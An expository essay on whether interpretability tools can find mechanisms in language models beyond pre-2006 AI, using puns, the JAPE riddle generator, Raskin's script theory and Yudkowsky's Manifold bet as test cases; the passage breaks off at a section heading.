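# Humor comprehension as a test of whether interpretability can find mechanisms beyond symbolic AI

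## Jokes, symbolic programs and the tools for looking inside a language model

A pun is a joke that rests on one word or sound with two meanings. Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a research demonstration for a Northeastern University course on the internal workings of neural networks, uses the example "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with battery." The sentence has two readings because "charged" and "battery" each have two meanings. Police can charge a violent suspect with battery, the crime of using unlawful force on somebody, and an owner can charge a phone, which is powered by a battery.

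Computational humor is the study of how computers might recognise, explain and produce jokes. For decades its programs were symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, which is built from hand-written rules and facts over discrete symbols. These programs could handle a few narrow kinds of joke. Large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can explain and write many kinds of joke without being given rules for it. Interpretability research tries to work out what computations such a network performs. Jokes are a good test case for that research because the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that it recovers only kinds of cognition already known from older AI.

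"Getting" a joke covers four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Detection means deciding whether a text is a joke. Location means picking out the word that carries the pun, here "battery". Explanation means stating the two readings and how the text brings them together, and generation means writing a new joke. In *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of the field, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) point out that a detector can be right through a statistical fluke, while a coherent explanation rarely arises by chance. But explanations take much more work to grade, and researchers have often settled for simpler tasks. In a 2017 competition, systems received a text with the pun word already marked and had to pick its meanings from WordNet, a large dictionary database. One entry, by Oele and Evang, cut the text at every possible point, kept the cut whose two halves had least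 in common, and looked up the meaning that suited each half. On the iPhone joke, the cut would presumably fall right after "iPhone". The method can find both meanings without testing whether their combination is funny.

Puns also differ in what the two meanings share. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes homographic puns, which use one spelling with two meanings, from heterographic puns, which use two spellings with the same sound. "Battery" is homographic. The joke that a crab never shares its toys because it is "shellfish" uses a loosely heterographic pun on "selfish".

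### What a rule-based program could do

Symbolic AI got furthest with generation, and the program JAPE (Joke Analysis and Production Engine), from the University of Edinburgh in the 1990s, shows how. JAPE writes riddles. One asks what you get when you cross a sheep and a kangaroo, and the answer is "a woolly jumper", a jumper being a sweater in British English. Its makers, Binsted and Ritchie, in *A symbolic description of punning riddles and its computer implementation*, describe four stores of material in the first version:

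- The lexicon holds an entry for each meaning of a word or phrase. "Jumper" has two entries, one for a warm piece of clothing and one for a thing that leaps, with "kangaroo" as the typical example. The entries contain nothing about humor.
- The homophone base lists pairs of entries that sound the same and have unrelated meanings.
- Six schemata lay down which relations must hold between the words of a riddle.
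- Fourteen templates supply stock sentences with gaps.

The program then builds the riddle in seven steps.

1. It takes a common noun phrase from the lexicon, "woolly jumper".
2. It selects a schema that the phrase fits. This one replaces the second word with a homophone and makes up a nonsense meaning from the first word and the homophone.
3. It places "woolly" and the clothing sense of "jumper" in the schema.
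4. It follows the link in the homophone base from the clothing sense to the leaping sense.
5. It selects a template, which also settles which facts to fetch. The "What do you get when you cross" template needs a typical thing that each word describes.
6. It fetches "sheep" for "woolly" and "kangaroo" for "jumper", and writes out question and answer.
7. It checks the result. A riddle about crossing a sheep with a jumper would fail, because it gives away the answer, and so would any sensible question with an ordinary phrase as its answer.

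A different template at step 5 produces a question about what to call a sheep that can leap. Everything specific to joking is in the schemata and their links to templates, where anyone can inspect it. This design also limits the program's range. JAPE's first version could write only riddles with a noun phrase as the answer, so it could not have produced the iPhone joke, which is a statement.

The riddles were recognisable as jokes but mostly poor. Binsted and Ritchie, in *An implemented model of punning riddles*, report that fourteen volunteers gave 188 of them an average score of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The better ones included "What do you call a murderer that has fibre? A cereal killer." That trial had no human-written riddles for comparison. Binsted (1996), in *Machine humour*, included some in a test of the second version, JAPE-2, which drew on WordNet. At a science festival, 122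 children, most of them aged eight to eleven, heard sets of twenty texts on tape and marked whether each was a joke and how funny it was. Ritchie, Munro and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating humorous properties of texts*, reanalysed the data and found much narrower gaps between the kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Judged a joke, 1996 analysis | Judged a joke, 2008 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| JAPE-2 riddles | 60% | 55.9% |
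| Human-written riddles | 81% | 61.2% |
| Sensible questions and answers | 20% | 47.9% |
| Nonsense questions and answers | 23% | 45.6% |

The two analyses differ even on how many texts of each kind there were. The thesis counts 100 by JAPE-2, and the later paper counts 80. Both place JAPE-2 below the human writers and above the non-jokes, so that order seems reliable, but the size of the gaps does not. Among texts that a child had accepted as jokes, Binsted found average funniness ratings of 3.14 out of 5 for JAPE-2 and 3.57 for the human riddles. The children also agreed with each other very little. Ritchie and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.053, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This low agreement is a problem for using human ratings as the standard for a machine's grasp of humor, at least when children rate punning riddles.

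Binsted chose generation because she considered a joke-understanding program infeasible. A generator can work with whatever facts it has, but a program for understanding has to handle jokes that other people wrote, and it fails whenever a fact is missing. For the iPhone joke, it would need to store the facts that phones contain batteries and need charging, that police arrest people and charge them with crimes, that battery is such a crime, and that phones don't commit crimes. (Linguists call a bundle of linked knowledge like this a script.) Facts caused problems even for JAPE-2, which produced the riddle "What do you call a clever feat? Cunning away" because WordNet lists "running away" as a kind of feat.

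### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Nobody types such facts into a language model. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with", the model gives some probability to "assault", "theft" and "battery".

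Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps in between. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there to the current vector. At "with", one head might bring in information from "iPhone" and another from "arrested". The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It responds to patterns in the vector and adds further vectors depending on which patterns it finds. If x is the vector at one position, a layer computes,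 leaving out a rescaling step:

x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

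Information flows only forward through the text, so the vectors at "iPhone" and "charged" do not change when the model processes "battery". If a model reinterprets the setup in light of the punchline, it has to do so at "battery" or later. Because every part of a layer adds to the same stream, a researcher can split the final score for "battery" into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLPs.

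How often models produce the pun depends on their size and the context. Neural Mechanics gave 205 puns without their last word to five models of Meta's Llama family. The smallest, with 3 billion weights, completed 16% of them as puns on average, and the largest, with 405 billion, completed 41%. For 88 of the puns, every model nearly always chose a literal word. The demonstration then took 50 of these 88 and put two other jokes before each, completed either literally or as puns, with the iPhone line as its example of such a prompt. The largest model produced the pun 22% of the time after literal completions and 64% of the time after punning ones. The model with 8 billion weights did so 8% and 10% of the time. The larger models can therefore produce many of these puns, and mostly do so when the jokes before them are completed as puns. The percentages don't show whether such a model represents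 both meanings of "battery" or just continues a run of odd last words. Asking it for an explanation would not show this either, since models' explanations of their own predictions can sound plausible without matching the computation behind them, as in several studies cited by Ferrando and colleagues.

### Tools for reading activations

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer to show which word the model would favor if it skipped the remaining layers. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page of notes from the same course, gives the example "Miles Davis plays the", where the favored word changes from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", then "trumpet". On the iPhone line, "assault" might lead in the middle layers and "battery" overtake it near the end. That would show roughly where in the network "battery" becomes the favored word.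 It would not show which meaning of "battery" was responsible, because both have the same spelling, so a researcher would also have to watch related words such as "charger". Early layers may also store information in a format that the unembedding matrix does not fit, and a word that the lens shows may play no part in the computation. When models translate from French to Chinese, the lens shows English words in between, but *Week 1* cautions that the matrix may turn any vector into English because it learned mostly from English.

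A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. In the version that Northeastern's *Week 4* applies to puns, one averages the activations for a few dozen puns, subtracts the average for ordinary sentences, and calls the result the "pun direction". A new sentence gets a score:

score = activation · pun direction

A high score from the probe counts as "pun". For the two readings of "battery", a researcher could train a more useful probe to separate sentences about phones from sentences about assault, then apply it to the last word of the joke. High accuracy doesn't prove that the model has already computed the answer, since a probe can learn the task by itself. A common check is to train a second probe on scrambled labels and see how well it does. Puns and ordinary sentences also tend to differ in style and vocabulary, so a "pun direction" may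 instead represent the tone of joke books.

With a probe the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such decision. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and one hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, with the concepts overlapping. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation z as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and hope that each stands for one concept. Training minimises

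‖z − reconstruction‖² + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero. At "battery" in the joke, one might find a feature for phone parts and a feature for violent crime active together, which would be direct evidence of two readings at once. But people, or other language models, put names to features by looking at the texts that activate them most, and weaker activations can follow a different pattern. The reconstruction also loses something. Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that these errors disturb the model's predictions far more than random noise does.

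All three tools detect information in the activations, but a model may carry information that it never uses. For example, a probe might find the phone sense of "battery" at the last word of the iPhone joke. Because the word usually means the phone part, that sense may appear whenever the model reads it, without affecting what the model writes next. To find out whether the model uses the sense, researchers have to change it in the activations and look at the output.

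### Tools for changing activations

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For the iPhone joke, a researcher could run the model on "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with" and store the activations, then run it on the same line about a burglar, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the stored one. If the score of "battery" rises relative to that of "assault", the copied activation carries something that matters for the choice. This is bound to happen at the position of "iPhone" in the earliest layers, because patching there amounts to replacing "burglar" with "iPhone". It is more informative to see where the effect appears in later layers and at later positions, but even then the result may show only that mentioning a phone makes "battery" more likely, which can happen without a joke.

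A good pair of sentences for patching therefore differs in only one thing. Northeastern's *Week 5* gives this rule, but its exercise on puns doesn't follow it. The exercise compares "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" with a version in which three words are different, so a patch between the two could transfer information about the pun or only about the word "banana".

Patching of this kind tests whether a component is sufficient to shift the output, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activation with zeros, noise or its average over many texts, and measures how the output changes. If ablating one attention head makes "battery" less likely and leaves "assault" unchanged, the head contributes to the pun. A null result is less informative, because later components sometimes make up for the loss. Zeros and noise can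 also push the network into states that it never enters on ordinary text, and then the change in output is weak evidence of what the head normally does.

In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, x + αu, where u is the direction and α the strength. For instance, subtracting a direction for positive sentiment makes a model write negative text. One could add the pun direction while the model processes the iPhone line and see whether "battery" becomes more likely than "assault". If it does, that would show that the direction can influence the output, which a probe alone cannot show. It would not prove that the model relies on that direction when it isn't being steered, and a large enough α can change the output for reasons unrelated to puns.

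Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to show a whole chain of steps at once. In a 2024 forerunner described by Ferrando and colleagues, Marks and colleagues treated the features of sparse autoencoders, and their errors, as nodes in a causal network. To build an attribution graph, researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs that is made of sparse features, run it on one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the final scores. A graph for the iPhone line might contain one path from "iPhone" through phone parts to "battery", and another from "arrested" through violent crimes to the same word. But the graph describes the substitute, which matches the original imperfectly. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it would not explain why a head at "with" drew on "iPhone". The two paths remain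 a hypothesis until someone ablates or steers the same features in the original model and gets the predicted change.

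## The claim that interpretability has found only what older AI already knew

Yudkowsky accepts that these tools find things inside language models, but he holds that researchers have so far decoded only patterns that AI or cognitive science could already describe before deep learning. In his view, nobody has decoded the patterns behind language models' newer abilities, such as inventing jokes. He turned this claim into a bet on Manifold, a website where people wager play money on future events.

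### The question on Manifold

The answer to *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…* is yes if, in Yudkowsky's personal judgment, anyone has found a pattern or representation inside a language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He picked that year as an arbitrary point before the rise of deep learning.

Yudkowsky uses a finding about the Eiffel Tower as an example of what does not count. Researchers claimed to have located where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the tower is in France, and by changing the model there they could make it treat the tower as being in Rome. He points out that a symbolic programmer might have written the same idea as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). GPT-J probably does more with the fact, since it can explain how to reach the tower from Berlin. But the researchers decoded only the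 part that a symbolic program could also have contained, and did not show how GPT-J works out the directions.

He rules out several other findings in advance. A programmer could have stored the tower's position as coordinates and France as a region with a boundary, as video games did long before 2006, so coordinates inside a language model would not count either. When he wrote this, he knew of nobody who had found any. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical survey of the field, mentions features for longitude and latitude in Meta's Llama 2, but his rules exclude them.

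The exclusions also cover non-symbolic methods, so "what older AI already knew" is a much larger category than symbolic AI. One such method is k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar stored cases. Another is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with the prediction made one step later. Researchers knew both by 2006, as well as linear regression and algorithms from neuroscience.

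Yudkowsky cites jokes as evidence that these older methods, even together, fell short. He writes that they "did not suffice to, say, invent new funny jokes", carry on a realistic conversation or do intellectual work. (JAPE did write new riddles, but only from schemata people supplied.) An automatic summary of a comment he made in January 2025 also lists talking like a person among the things the older methods could not do.

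A copy of the page from May 9, 2026 shows a 26% chance of yes. The traders are betting on Yudkowsky's verdict, so this probability reflects both how strict they expect him to be and what they expect researchers to find.

### From familiar parts to unfamiliar abilities

The question rests on two premises. The first is that everything researchers have decoded in language models is of a kind that older AI had, and the second is that older AI could not invent jokes. If both are true, the decoded patterns cannot fully explain how language models invent jokes.

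The missing part may be quantity. JAPE-2 had a dictionary database, while Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers identified millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Perhaps millions of ordinary associations, with ordinary ways of looking them up, are enough to understand the iPhone joke. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody has shown this. A program with all those associations would still need to bring up phone parts and criminal charges at the right word and leave out everything else it stores. Until somebody explains how a model does this, the ability remains a mystery, even if all the components are old.

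Yudkowsky later added an argument about levels of abstraction in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears, not quantum fields, even though quantum fields in some sense determine everything the gears do. Similarly, he argues, transistor physics and the network's architecture fully explain a model's behavior without revealing what it is thinking. A person who understood everything about the weights, activations and training procedure would still be perplexed when the model did something unexpected.

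The levels he calls too low do not include features with labels such as "phone parts", which are meant to be a step up from raw activations. He objects to such findings for a different reason, which he gives when discussing a demonstration he admired. The research lab Transluce had collected, for every activation in a small Llama model, the texts that made it strongest, and had trained another model to summarise them in English. When its researchers asked the Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, it chose 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

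Yudkowsky applauded the repair because he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He also notes that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line Python program, and that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is not the same as knowing everything about the meaning of one. His standard is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. Researchers are far from understanding features that well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how some features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, one that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

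Deep Blue sets a standard of complete understanding, but the Manifold question is about novelty. Deep Blue's engineers understood all of it, yet nothing in it would have been news in 2006. On Manifold, Yudkowsky predicts that nobody will have "any inkling" of the cognition behind the newer abilities, and a partial discovery would be enough to refute that. For the iPhone joke, researchers would have to explain how the model gets from two active meanings of "battery" to treating their combination as a joke, but they would not have to account for every number in the model.

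### Three meanings of "beyond symbolic AI"

People who say that a mechanism goes beyond symbolic AI may mean any of three things:

- It is non-symbolic: nobody could write it as a manageable set of rules over symbols that stand for nameable things. "Manageable" is needed here because a computer that runs a transformer is itself following rules over symbols, so in the loosest sense everything in the model is symbolic.
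- It is new: AI and cognitive science did not know it in 2006, even as a statistical method or a finding about the brain.
- It is enabling: it supports an ability that older AI lacked.

A mechanism can have one of these properties without the others. For example, k-nearest neighbours is non-symbolic, but it is neither new nor, by itself, enabling.

The induction head, a circuit of two attention heads, is symbolic and old, but quite possibly enabling. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats "Michael". When the model processes "Jordan", an early head marks it as the token that comes after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later head searches for a token with that mark, finds "Jordan" and raises its score as the next word. A programmer could write this as one rule that finds the word's previous occurrence and repeats what followed it. The rule would not have been new in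 2006. Yet Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence, mostly behavioral, that such heads are a crucial part of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights. No older program could do that across arbitrary kinds of text.

A mechanism could also be new but useless for humor comprehension, such as a previously unknown geometric method of storing the days of the week. Ten thousand working joke schemata extracted from a language model would be symbolic and useful for it. Whether they were new would depend on whether one counts the individual schemata or the idea of a schema, which JAPE already had.

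Yudkowsky makes two of the three demands. The pattern has to be new, and his closing paragraph refers to representations that support abilities "original to the era of deep learning", which is the enabling sense. A pattern would not meet his standard just by being non-symbolic.

### The candidates

Several discoveries from 2024 to 2026 look foreign enough to be counterexamples. Measured against the three meanings, they come out as follows. (Features that stand for a rhyme word before the model has written it are another candidate, and they belong with the question of how models plan punchlines.)

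| Finding | Non-symbolic? | New since 2006? | Enabling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on circles and helices | Yes | No | No |
| Belief-state geometry | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Curved manifolds for counting | Yes | No | No |
| Function vectors | In format, not in content | Doubtful | Perhaps |
| Three-stage symbol circuit | No | No | Perhaps |

The work on numbers began with a toy network. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right as well. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle, with 113 steps to the full circle, and to add angles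 with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The score of each possible answer c is then, in essence,

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is the number of times the angle goes around the circle as a number runs from 0 to 113. With k = 1 alone, 12 and 14 would score almost as high as 13, because a cosine is nearly flat at its peak. The network therefore uses five different values of k, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

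Models trained on ordinary text do something similar. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, examined three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as generalized helices, in which each number has a position along a line and on several circles. The models add by rotating around the circles. This method is clearly non-symbolic, but it is not new, because the trigonometry is centuries old. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal digits are a generalized helix too, with circles of length 10, 100 and so on. The method also doesn't give computers a new ability, since they could always add. It is surprising that a network arrived at this method by learning to predict text, which is a discovery about training.

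Beckmann and Queloz see more strangeness in how large models combine such methods. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 runs several mechanisms in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, others work out its last digit, and together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that researchers need new conceptions of understanding to fit such "strange minds". That might be true without any of the mechanisms being new in Yudkowsky's sense. Statisticians were already combining weak predictors by weighted vote in the 1990s, in methods such as boosting. A model might likewise recognise the iPhone pun through dozens of partial cues, in which case there would be no single joke mechanism to find.

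Belief-state geometry comes from a 2024 experiment in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial source that switches between a few hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities after every token. With three states, each set of probabilities, or belief, is a point in a triangle, and for the source they chose, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used a linear map to find the same fractal in the residual stream. Statisticians have computed beliefs about hidden states since the 1960s, so the pattern is familiar, although its shape inside a transformer is not and seems unlike anything in symbolic AI. The pattern could still be enabling if models keep such beliefs about everything a text leaves unsaid, such as whether "charged" will concern the police or a socket.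 The experiment can't show whether they do, because it used artificial sequences.

The best-known curved manifold comes from a 2025 study at Anthropic, in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve through a few dimensions of its activations. It represents the line width on a similar curve, and attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two align when space is running out. The nearest precedent is place cells in the brain, which neuroscientists have studied since the 1970s. Each place cell fires when an animal is at a particular spot, much as each feature along the model's curve responds to a particular range of character counts. Yudkowsky's exclusion of neuroscience applies here, and word processors could break lines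 long before 2006.

### Circuits that work with variables

Some researchers have found circuits that behave much like symbolic programs. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied one that Yang and colleagues had identified the year before. The model's task is to continue a pattern of arbitrary words, so it cannot rely on what it has learned about their meanings. In one version the third word repeats the first (ABA), as in "cup, tree, cup", and in the other it repeats the second (ABB). In the circuit's three stages, abstraction heads convert the words into variables, induction heads continue the pattern over the variables, and retrieval heads turn the predicted variable back into a word.

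Wessel tested the circuit by activation patching in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. Given two words and no examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. When Wessel copied in the outputs of sixteen of the model's 208 attention heads from a run with ten examples, the figure rose to 56%. Given the same two words, the model repeated the first or the second depending on which rule the other run had followed. In Llama 3.1-8B, given a single example, patching the induction heads worked about as well when the two runs had no words in common as when they shared words, as one would expect if the heads handle variables. In Gemma and Qwen 3-4B, much of the effect disappeared when the words differed, so those models don't fully separate the rule from the words.

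The same experiments help to interpret function vectors. A function vector is a direction extracted from runs in which a model performs a task from examples. Adding it to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without examples. Wessel built one for the ABA rule, and it raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86%. A random vector of the same length gave 0.5%. With the retrieval heads ablated, the function vector achieved only 13%. It seems to replace most of what the induction heads contribute, but it depends on the retrieval heads to turn the result into a word. The vector is non-symbolic in form, since it is a list of numbers, but its content is close to "the third item equals the first", which any symbolic programmer could have written. Storing a procedure as data for another part of the system to execute is also one of the oldest ideas in computing.

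The enabling sense is harder to judge. Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt is one of the abilities that separate language models from earlier programs, and these experiments show part of how it happens. But psychologists gave the task in these experiments to seven-month-old infants in 1999, and a short program could do it. Wessel found that on letter-string analogies (abc is to abd as def is to what?) the circuit also grows stronger with more examples, but left open whether this extends to richer reasoning.

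These circuits fit Yudkowsky's claim, since researchers looked inside a language model and again found something familiar. But they also make it less certain that the newer abilities rest on something symbolic AI had no concept of, which his claim might seem to imply. Language models may be better partly because training has made old operations flexible enough to work on any words.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), where he argues that single neurons in modern models are mostly readable as they are. In a preliminary audit of the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Some of his examples detect familiar concepts, such as a Trump neuron and a Titanic neuron.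 He also describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". No programmer would have defined that category, but it makes sense once one knows how it developed.

The essay drew sharp criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right. Knowing what each neuron responds to is like having a program's lexicon without its rules. If most neurons do turn out to have familiar meanings, whatever is new about language models must lie mainly in how the neurons work together.

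### Old words for new mechanisms

Some of these verdicts may be too harsh, because a correct description of a new mechanism can consist entirely of old words. Before 1953, chemists knew about helices, bases and hydrogen bonds, but nobody knew how those parts made up a molecule that could be copied. A critic who checked each word in the description of DNA's structure separately would have found nothing new. Any explanation that people can follow has to start from concepts they have, so a mechanism inside a language model will tend to look familiar once somebody has explained it well. This is partly why "numbers on a circle, added by trigonometry" sounds old.

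This objection only partly applies to Yudkowsky. He listed his exclusions in advance, and he asks about the whole pattern, so a new arrangement of old parts could qualify. But he gives no example of a finding he would accept, and he is the sole judge, which leaves room for hindsight. The enabling sense is less open to hindsight because what older programs could and could not do is recorded. One could ask whether a description of a mechanism would let a programmer build something that no program of 2006 could do. This test is hard, and failing it would not show ignorance, since people understand a good deal about brains without being able to build one. But a description that passed would be difficult to dismiss as old knowledge under a new name.

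The methods also favor familiar results. A probe finds only what the researcher has decided to look for, and people label features with the words they have. Beckmann and Queloz warn that not every feature will correspond to a human concept. One that doesn't would probably get a misleading label or be classed as uninterpretable. So reports of mostly familiar patterns are poor evidence that models contain nothing else. Yudkowsky himself thinks they contain something unfamiliar that nobody has interpreted.

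There may also be no explanation short enough for a person to understand. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want a detailed account of a model whose weights fill terabytes, yet one short enough to keep in mind, and that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. This is a strong argument against summarising a whole model but a weaker one against explaining a single ability, since two formulas describe most of what the modular addition network does. However, that network had only one task to learn, and training had pushed it towards simple solutions. Nobody knows whether the ability to invent a joke can be described as briefly.

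*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the groups best placed to find out whether such patterns exist, had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly useful for AI safety. If the Manifold question resolves to no, the patterns may be beyond present methods, they may not exist in a form people can understand, or too few researchers may have been looking.

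Searching for the mechanism behind one ability makes these possibilities easier to tell apart, if someone has written down beforehand what the mechanism should look like. Mathematics supplied the candidate mechanisms for addition, but those for jokes have to come from theories of humor.

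## Script opposition: a joke as two clashing readings of one text

Researchers traditionally sort theories of humor into three groups. Superiority theories attribute laughter to the failings of a target, release theories to the easing of tension, and incongruity theories to a combination of two things that do not fit together. Linguists have worked mainly with incongruity, according to Krikmann's *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour* (2006). Their theories are the easiest to turn into predictions about a language model, because they concern the text of a joke and the knowledge a reader needs to interpret it.

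### Suls's two-stage model

In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls drew a flowchart of how a listener gets a joke. Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, breaks this two-stage model down into steps. (Graeme Ritchie was one of the two makers of JAPE.)

1. The listener takes in the opening, forms an idea of the story and predicts how it will continue.
2. As long as the text matches the predictions, the listener keeps going. If it matches to the end, there is no surprise and no laughter.
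3. If the text conflicts with a prediction before the ending, the result is puzzlement.
4. If the ending conflicts with a prediction, the listener looks for a "cognitive rule" that makes the ending follow from the rest. The rule can be a logical proposition, a definition or a fact of experience.
5. If the listener finds a rule, the result is laughter. If not, it is puzzlement again.

The conflict at the ending is the incongruity, and finding the rule is the resolution. In one of Suls's examples, a jury finds O'Riley not guilty of armed robbery, and he asks, "does that mean I can keep the money?" Suls thought listeners expect him to ask whether he can go. His question makes sense once they realize that only the robber would have the money. Ritchie doubts that listeners predict any particular remark, since O'Riley might just as well have said "Thank you".

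The iPhone joke fits the flowchart badly. The first conflict comes at "arrested", because nobody arrests a phone, and in the flowchart a conflict before the ending should lead to puzzlement. If the listener accepts a criminal phone, as people accept talking animals in stories, the last word hardly conflicts with anything, since police do charge suspects with battery. Instead, it explains why the sentence is about a phone.

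Ritchie's later book chapter, *Incongruity resolution*, distinguishes three ways in which a joke can involve incongruity: the punchline puzzles the listener, who then works it out; the setup raises a question that the punchline answers; or the final interpretation still contains an inconsistency. O'Riley's question is the first kind. The iPhone joke raises a question and answers it, but it also keeps an inconsistency, because having a battery doesn't make a phone capable of assault. Someone looking for incongruity inside a language model would therefore have to look at different points in the two jokes. Signs of a conflict should appear at the end of O'Riley's joke, but at "arrested" in the iPhone joke, where they might weaken at "battery".

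### Raskin's two conditions

Suls described what a listener does. The linguist Victor Raskin wanted to know what the text itself must be like, and in *Semantic Mechanisms of Humor* (1985) he set out to find the necessary and sufficient conditions for a text to be funny. His script-based theory has two:

- The text is compatible, fully or in part, with two different scripts.
- The two scripts are opposite in a special sense.

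A joke's two scripts must be opposed as well as compatible with its text. "He went to the bank" fits scripts about both money and rivers but isn't funny. The opposition sets a real situation against an unreal one, and Raskin distinguishes three forms: actual against non-actual, expected against unexpected, and possible against impossible. Behind these he often finds contrasts that matter in human life, such as good and bad, life and death, or decent and obscene. Most of the opposed scripts are what linguists call local antonyms, which are opposites only within one text.

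Raskin's favourite example is about a patient who asks in a "bronchial whisper" whether the doctor is at home. "No," whispers the doctor's young and pretty wife. "Come right in." Krikmann goes through Raskin's analysis, which starts from a dictionary:

1. Raskin lists the meanings of every word, and rules for combining them select those that fit together. The patient's question comes out as a request by somebody with a history of illness to know whether the physician is in the house.
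2. He adds what each sentence presupposes and implies.
3. A problem then appears. A patient has no reason to enter if the doctor is out, so why does the wife invite him in? The rules can answer only that she has failed to understand what he came for.
4. The listener looks for another script and finds a visit to a lover. A lover would want the husband to be out. Whispering, which came from a sore throat in the medical script, now serves secrecy, and the wife's looks become relevant.

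The text fits both scripts up to and including the whispering, and the scripts are opposite because only one of the visits is decent. The invitation is the trigger that makes the listener switch scripts.

Krikmann objects that Raskin's rules don't cover the leap in step 4. The listener makes it by trial and error, using general knowledge of the world, which Raskin brings in whenever the rules are not enough. Binsted expected a joke-understanding program to fail at this same step. A language model that explains the joke correctly must somehow get from an absent doctor to a lover. This is the step an interpretability researcher would most like to understand, and the theory describes it in the least detail.

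The iPhone joke meets the conditions, though not neatly. Its scripts are using a phone and arresting a suspect. Neither covers the whole text, because "arrested" doesn't belong in the phone script and "iPhone" doesn't belong in the arrest script. Even "charged with battery" only half fits a phone, since people don't talk about charging a phone "with battery". Raskin allows for such partial fits with the words "in part". The opposition is between the possible and the impossible, since a phone can need charging but can't attack people.

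Raskin also treats joking as a separate mode of communication, in which the usual rules about being truthful, clear and informative are replaced by rules that serve the joke. Listeners who expect a joke start in this mode, while others try a serious interpretation first and switch when it fails. The Llama experiment on unfinished puns fits this idea, though the largest model may simply have imitated the preceding punning jokes.

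### Six knowledge resources

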